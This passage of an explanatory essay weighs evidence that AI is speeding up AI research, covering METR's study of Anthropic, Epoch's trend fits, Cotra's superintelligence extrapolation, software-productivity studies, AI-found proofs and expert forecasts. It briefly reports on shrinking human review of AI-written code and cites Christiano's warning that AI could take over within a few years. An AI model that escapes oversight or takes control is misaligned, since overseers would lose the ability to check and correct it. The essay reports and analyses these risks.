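All of these numbers are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. The evidence that it is close to twofold is much weaker.

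### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. Anthropic's training runs may still have been getting bigger, but growth at a steady rate would not explain why progress sped up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that share would mean AI alone had made it 1.8 times as fast. Other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and AI's share grew later.

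This attribution matters more to the explosion claim than the figure of 1.9 does. Epoch AI found that the public index's growth rate had already risen by about the same proportion, 90 per cent, in April 2024. Epoch links that acceleration to reasoning models and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. AI was doing little AI research at the time, so an acceleration of this size can come from a new training method. METR therefore needed other evidence to conclude that AI caused most of the latest one.

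Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge it. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which were right.

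Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but withholding the details leaves the public little means of testing METR's judgement. One reason to take that judgement seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

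Critics have pointed to the lack of checkable evidence and the role of money. The sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Sceptics argue that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than the capability of its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

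METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this, because companies also use compute to run experiments and AI assistants. If Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments, progress could speed up without any help from AI. Paying for more assistants, by contrast, is one way of having AI do more of the research, so it doesn't undermine METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI. It does mean that the acceleration could fade if the money ran out.

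The study's most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a person's own speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes a program 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run. The developers in METR's 2025 trial also believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

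Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish reports that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The successor claim requires AI to work without human researchers, so the study doesn't directly confirm it.

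METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

### Why the public index shows less

The ECI shows no comparable change in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration from that trend would raise the public index by about 27 points a year. Naam therefore has a reasonable basis for claiming that progress has not sped up.

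The public and internal records can differ partly because companies finish models before they release them. If every model came out four months after its developer finished it, the two records would rise at the same rate, but any change of speed would appear four months later in the public one. METR's calculation included unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest of these models was 1.7 instead of 1.9.

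The public record also tracks the best model from any company. Suppose Anthropic starts a year 10 points behind the leader and catches up while the leader gains 15 points. Anthropic has gained 25 points, but the public record has risen by only 15. Some of Anthropic's acceleration might be this kind of catching up, which would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The two indexes may also contain different benchmarks, and a company can improve faster on the abilities that one of them tests.

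Naam and METR could both be right, since Naam's claim is about the public record and METR's is about Anthropic. If Anthropic's internal models are on a steeper trend, the public index should steepen as the company releases them. If it doesn't, much of the apparent acceleration probably came from catching up or from the choice of benchmarks.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for acceleration over a longer period. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbolic one, to earlier data on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. This is a better test than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

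Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. For time horizons, the lines describe the logarithm, so the horizons themselves grew exponentially. Several other accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

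The fourth measure, an index based on a benchmark called WeirdML, followed one straight line. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

Epoch's results support METR's caution about well-specified tasks. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The two straight lines also suggest that a new method sped up progress once, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the slope to keep getting steeper.

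### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

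METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's assessment of this risk in a review of the company's February risk report, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that a survey of staff about their use of the models was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of research ability.

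In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

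"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically true of 1.97 but misleads readers about how close the company was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

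Anthropic's later statements moved closer to METR's. In September, the system card (the report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. At the start of November, the amended share-offering document warned that the company "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the warning concerned future models and that Anthropic had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold.

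Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends on how one counts AI's share, since if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, the acceleration due to AI is only 1.8. More importantly, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so nobody can tell with confidence whether the rate is above or below 2. Anthropic says in its filing that its data arrive late and that it may recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

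### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that to double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra first treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast as before to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the total acceleration and AI's share of it.

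Her second step accounts for experiments, since software progress requires both researchers and compute to test their ideas. If the two matter equally in the standard economic formula, progress rises with the square root of research labour. Making software progress two to three times faster then requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, which she compares to researchers experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This speedup is more valuable than ten times as many researchers, since large teams lose time to coordination.

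Cotra says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible. The second step is especially sensitive to the weight the formula gives labour. Making software progress 2.5 times faster needs only 3.7 times as much labour if the weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 21 times as much if it is 0.3. Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls. The match is weak support because both numbers are so uncertain.

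She then supposes that the acceleration compounds, as in Good's loop. This would lead to superintelligence within a year, on what she calls a naive extrapolation.

Whether acceleration compounds depends on how much progress it takes to double the speed again. Suppose each doubling takes as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years. At today's doubled speed, the next three doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the total never exceeds two years. If the progress required also doubles each time, every doubling takes 12 months, which is still very fast but gives no explosion within a fixed period. If the progress required triples each time, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the acceleration fades. METR has observed only one change of speed, so we can't tell from its data which of these cases is closest to the truth.

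Cotra's steps suggest that the next doubling would be demanding. In the example where compute and software used to contribute equally, software must contribute seven units instead of three to go from twice to four times the old pace. By the square rule, effective labour has to rise from 9 to 49 times its original level, more than a fivefold increase, even before ideas get harder to find.

According to the staff polls, the gain from AI doubled in a few months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow fivefold in a little over nine months, so AI could conceivably double the pace of progress a second time within a year. But this argument relies on the evidence that METR trusted least, and it assumes that the gain keeps doubling as the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Even then, progress at four times the old pace would not by itself bring superintelligence. That also depends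 on how far today's systems are from it, which the AECI can't measure.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and says he writes only on his own behalf, distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

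He accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. He points to the phrase "well-specified tasks" and suspects that human researchers usually specify them, following goals set by managers. He slightly misreads the phrase, which describes the tasks METR used to measure the models' ability, not the assignments Anthropic's researchers give Claude. But his conclusion fits what the staff told METR, which is that AI mostly acts as an assistant.

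Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, and such a ban would restrict his employer. His distinction between strong and weak recursion doesn't depend on that view, and it separates two of the claims in the superintelligence argument. Strong recursion is essentially the successor claim. Weak recursion can be true even if the successor claim is false, and it can still make progress much faster, as Ball says.

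The two kinds become harder to separate as the speed-up grows. If AI makes a researcher 10 times as productive, the work it can't shorten must fit into a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. With a 49-fold gain, the limit is about 2 per cent. For work that once took 40 hours, that leaves at most about 50 minutes for everything only a person could do, including choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. People could still set the goals in that time, but they could check little of the work themselves. Cotra's extrapolation therefore requires AI to take over most of the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked.

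## Evidence from workplaces, science and the economy

Most people who write code with AI work outside the AI companies. Researchers can follow their work from the first line of code to the product customers use to find out how much of AI's help lasts to the end.

### More code, slightly more software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

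AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used the tools and kept growing with practice. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two stricter statistical methods gave gains of under 20 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that builds up over time.

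Conditions at this company were unusually good for AI. It did not limit use of the tools, and its monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Even so, the gain was only 12 per cent in code repositories created before 2022, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones.

The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure would miss faults that take a year to cause trouble.

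Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output rose at every stage, but by less and less:

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
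|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. They also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than they had before.

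Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort substitute for each other very weakly, with an elasticity of 0.25. (At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human effort.) A simple formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

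Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI speeds up, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, finished output Y rises to 1.24. If A rises without limit, Y never passes 1.26. Nearly all the benefit has already arrived, and better code-writing AI would add almost nothing.

That ceiling lasts only as long as people do the second stage. The company that He and colleagues studied raised its ceiling by handing much of the reviewing to AI. So the small rise in releases is good evidence that AI doesn't yet do a software developer's whole job, as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also suggest. But we can't infer much from it about what would happen if AI did the whole job, which is the case that matters for the successor claim.

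### Adoption and jobs

If AI could do most cognitive work cheaply, employers would eventually need fewer people for it. The effect might appear first in hiring, since a firm can stop recruiting beginners long before it dismisses anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in American payroll records. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

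For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

Both findings can be right, because a firm that hires fewer graduates barely changes the pay and hours of its existing staff. The American result is also harder to attribute to AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The Stanford comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but it can't rule out every other reason a firm might cut junior programmers in particular.

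Use of AI was spreading quickly from a low base. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 9 per cent in summer 2025. All three sets of figures predate the agents of 2026. They show that chatbots and early coding tools didn't transform employment within three years, but Bostrom and Harris didn't predict that they would.

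### Proofs that people can't yet follow

Mathematics has changed much faster than office work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others.

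NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. Together they worked about 880,000 hours, as many as one person would work full-time in about 440 years. Their organisation resembled Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but they worked on one problem rather than in virtually every domain.

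Mathematicians mostly believe the proof because OpenAI also wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, and the code compiled. But several mathematicians told NPR that they had learned little from the 166-page paper meant for people.

How much the agents achieved on their own is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, using AI tools, and OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew what approach he and Alpöge were taking. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Choosing an approach is the part of research that AI agents have done worst in experiments, so the result is much better evidence of research judgement if the agents found theirs without a hint.

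In OpenAI's result, a smooth outside force also pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this, as The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that needs no outside force. Late that month, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.

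OpenAI followed its proof in October by releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so neither number is a count of verified theorems.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

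1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks are as important as the others because a computer will verify a proof of the wrong theorem. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code states the real problem, but the certificate covers this. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and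 found no errors. The proof could be wrong only if all of these programs share an unnoticed fault.

Nobody fully understands the proof. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me" and that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems, but its second version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. In early December the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians are still studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may have been able to solve the problem unaided.

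This is some of the best evidence available for the possibility claim. Lucas and Penrose argued that mathematicians have an insight that no computer can match. A finite list of proofs can't refute their argument, because it is about what computers can do in principle, but it has become hard to name any mathematics where the supposed human advantage shows up.

Bostrom's book imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Bostrom's example illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to terrible behaviour, not how intelligent a system must be to find the proof. Claude found it without being superintelligent in virtually all domains. Understanding AI suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond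 mathematics and code, and that the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding.

One reason to expect such a limit is that other sciences have nothing like Lean. An AI system can propose thousands of proofs, most of them flawed, and keep one that Lean accepts. A chemist given thousands of proposed drugs has to make and test them, and a trial in patients takes years. This slows discovery and deprives developers of the quick, reliable scores that made AI so good at mathematics.

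### Whether discovery has sped up

A few spectacular successes need not change the overall pace of a field, so METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checks whether the slope of long public records of discoveries changed around January 2026. The study appeared in August, before that autumn's proofs. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, the flaws through which attackers can break into a program. People reported 6 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the earlier rate. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft's total was running at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. In one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10 per cent in the first half of 2026,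 while the number of all reported vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent. Many of the new finds may be minor, but attacks can also come months or years after a discovery.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Monthly combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, though more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The Millennium Prize Problems were too few to reveal a trend, since people had solved only one in 26 years. Computer-checked solutions to two more within three months make METR's cautious verdict on mathematics look out of date.

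The third finding matters most to the explosion claim. METR looked at seven records of how efficiently computers do a fixed task and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, with no gain credited to AI. In nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, AI's five contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

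That contest is close to real AI research, so the result is surprising given Anthropic's report that Claude made some training code 52 times faster. Claude's starting code probably left more room for improvement, whereas a contestant has to beat everything earlier contestants tried. If so, the contest is the better guide to frontier research.

METR suggests other explanations. People have spent huge sums on using AI to find vulnerabilities and perhaps much less on these contests. AI companies may also be making similar discoveries and keeping them secret. The public record therefore can't rule out faster progress inside the companies, but people who believe in it have to rely on evidence like METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

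More papers don't amount to faster science either. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed arXiv papers up to June and found that the number of results per paper, counted as figures, tables and theorems, hadn't increased. Errors in theorems hadn't become rarer since 2022. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where titles and abstracts became more alike.

### Robots and Harris's labour-saving machine

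In his talk, Harris describes superintelligent AI as the perfect labour-saving device. He says it could design machines that build other machines to do any physical work, powered by sunlight and for little more than the cost of raw materials. He expects this to end human drudgery and most intellectual work.

The first step is plausible if the possibility claim is true, because designing a robot is cognitive work. The later steps need mines, factories and a lot of testing. A design that works in simulation can fail because a cable wears out after 10,000 bends, and finding that out requires bending a real cable 10,000 times. A superintelligence might need fewer tests than human engineers do, but Harris gives no reason to think it would need none.

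Robots have become better at repeating a task reliably and at working in unfamiliar places. In 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours of operation. The same year, another company, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it often made mistakes. Human cleaners and mechanics combine both abilities, since they do varied work in new places and seldom fail. Both reports come from the companies that make the robots, which had an incentive to choose tasks that their robots do well.

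The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks the kind of AI that already exists can probably solve robotics. He may be right, but even if robots stayed clumsy, that wouldn't count against any of the four claims in the superintelligence argument, which all concern cognitive work. It would count against Harris's picture of what follows, and would slow any version of the intelligence explosion that depends on building more chip factories and power stations.

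### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, propose a general explanation for why such capable AI has changed so little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage moves at its own pace, and adoption is usually the slowest.

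Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the need for testing to slow AI further, and they think this is mostly good.

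The software studies fit this theory well. Developers with powerful tools produced far more code, but releases rose only modestly because the surrounding work hadn't changed. Even at a company whose management was pushing hard for AI, output took ten months to double.

Smith draws nearly the opposite lesson from electrification. He argues that a technology spreads quickly once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and he cites research on electric power and computer-controlled machines in which the local gains came fast and were soon complete. The two accounts are compatible, because a single factory could change quickly once it was worth rebuilding, while the economy took decades because factories reached that point at different times. AI might become worth adopting in many occupations at once, since the same model can serve all of them and customers don't have to install new machinery.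 The theory of normal technology would then describe the years before that point better than the years after it.

A more basic reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption is weak evidence about what AI can do. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, didn't depend on firms reorganising. Their theory mainly contradicts the last of the enthusiasts' predictions that Williams identified, that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived. Someone could accept everything they say about hospitals and factories and still believe that superintelligence will arrive.

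They also argue separately about ability. They think AI will far outperform people at few real tasks, as it has at chess, because human limits are rarely that severe, particularly when people have good tools of their own. Mathematics now looks like a strong candidate for such a task. Whether it's an exception, as chess was, or the first of many depends largely on how much other work can be checked as easily.

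Slow adoption elsewhere is also weak evidence about research inside AI companies. An AI company can use a new model before anyone else and can redesign its own work without a customer's permission. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage hardly applies when the developer and the user are the same company, although scarce computing power and slow experiments still limit its research.

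One human bottleneck that does affect AI development is the need to check the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, about 17 per cent of pull requests contained traces of AI-written code, and human review generally declined as those traces became more common. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no sign of AI. Public code may not be typical of what these organisations do in private, but the trend is in the same direction as at the company that He and colleagues studied. When AI produces more than people can read, organisations tend to read less of it, which removes a limit on speed but also one of the main ways to check the quality of the work.

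## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

One way to assess the arrival claim is to ask the people who build AI when they expect human-level machines. They know a lot that never appears in benchmarks or company reports. But building AI systems is a different skill from predicting when somebody will build a much better one. AI researchers have also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, whereas weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right.

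### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the largest surveys. It invites everyone who recently published in certain leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016.

AI Impacts asks some respondents when they expect *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use them. Each respondent gives probabilities for various dates, assuming that science continues undisrupted. AI Impacts averages these probabilities, and its headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

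| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the next two from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the last from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts didn't publish the survey behind the last row until September 2026, so its respondents had not seen the agents of the past two years.

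The gap between the last two columns is odd. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the latest survey's forecast puts it 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

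One possible reason is that "task" suggests something short, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests everything a nurse does in a year. The people who answered about full automation had also just considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, so they had the hardest case in mind. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, the year 2042 is a very rough guide to what researchers believe, and it would be a mistake to quote either date without its question.

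Researchers were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a repost of a survey from 2012 and 2013, also reports a median of 10 per cent for superintelligence within two years of human-level machines, and 75 per cent within thirty years. The typical expert in these surveys thought superintelligence would probably come, but only after decades of further progress. Both surveys predate any evidence that AI speeds up AI research.

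### What each date refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects specific predictions from experts, the public and superforecasters, and later scores the predictions. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek describes this as the best attempt to forecast AI that its writer knows of. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. FRI sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

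Those dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. A 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 on that condition implies an overall chance of only about 40 per cent. AGI becomes more likely than not at some later date.

In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Both questions define success by a short list of tests. The first list includes playing an old video game, and the second includes assembling a model car. A system could pass either set of tests without being able to do a lawyer's or an engineer's whole job, which probably explains much of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

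The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its November 2026 update, which Mowshowitz quotes, forecasts when we will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work. Everyone in the group thinks the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The single piece of evidence that influenced the group most was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

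Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now heads the Alignment Research Center, is nearly as worried. He sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz quotes him describing superintelligence as systems "much better than humans at almost everything". Christiano acknowledges that such estimates rest on little. In a lecture reproduced by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he warns of a high risk that AI takes over within three years, but says that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases can quantify that risk.

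Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gave later dates in August 2026. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview that Patel published, he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every human at any job around 2033. He also expected the second milestone to follow the first within about a year. His dates are further apart than that because the second step might take much longer in some scenarios, which makes its median date later.

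Dwarkesh Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, 2026). Matching the best experts would be an enormous advance, but Bostrom's superintelligence would have to greatly exceed them.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research | 2027 |
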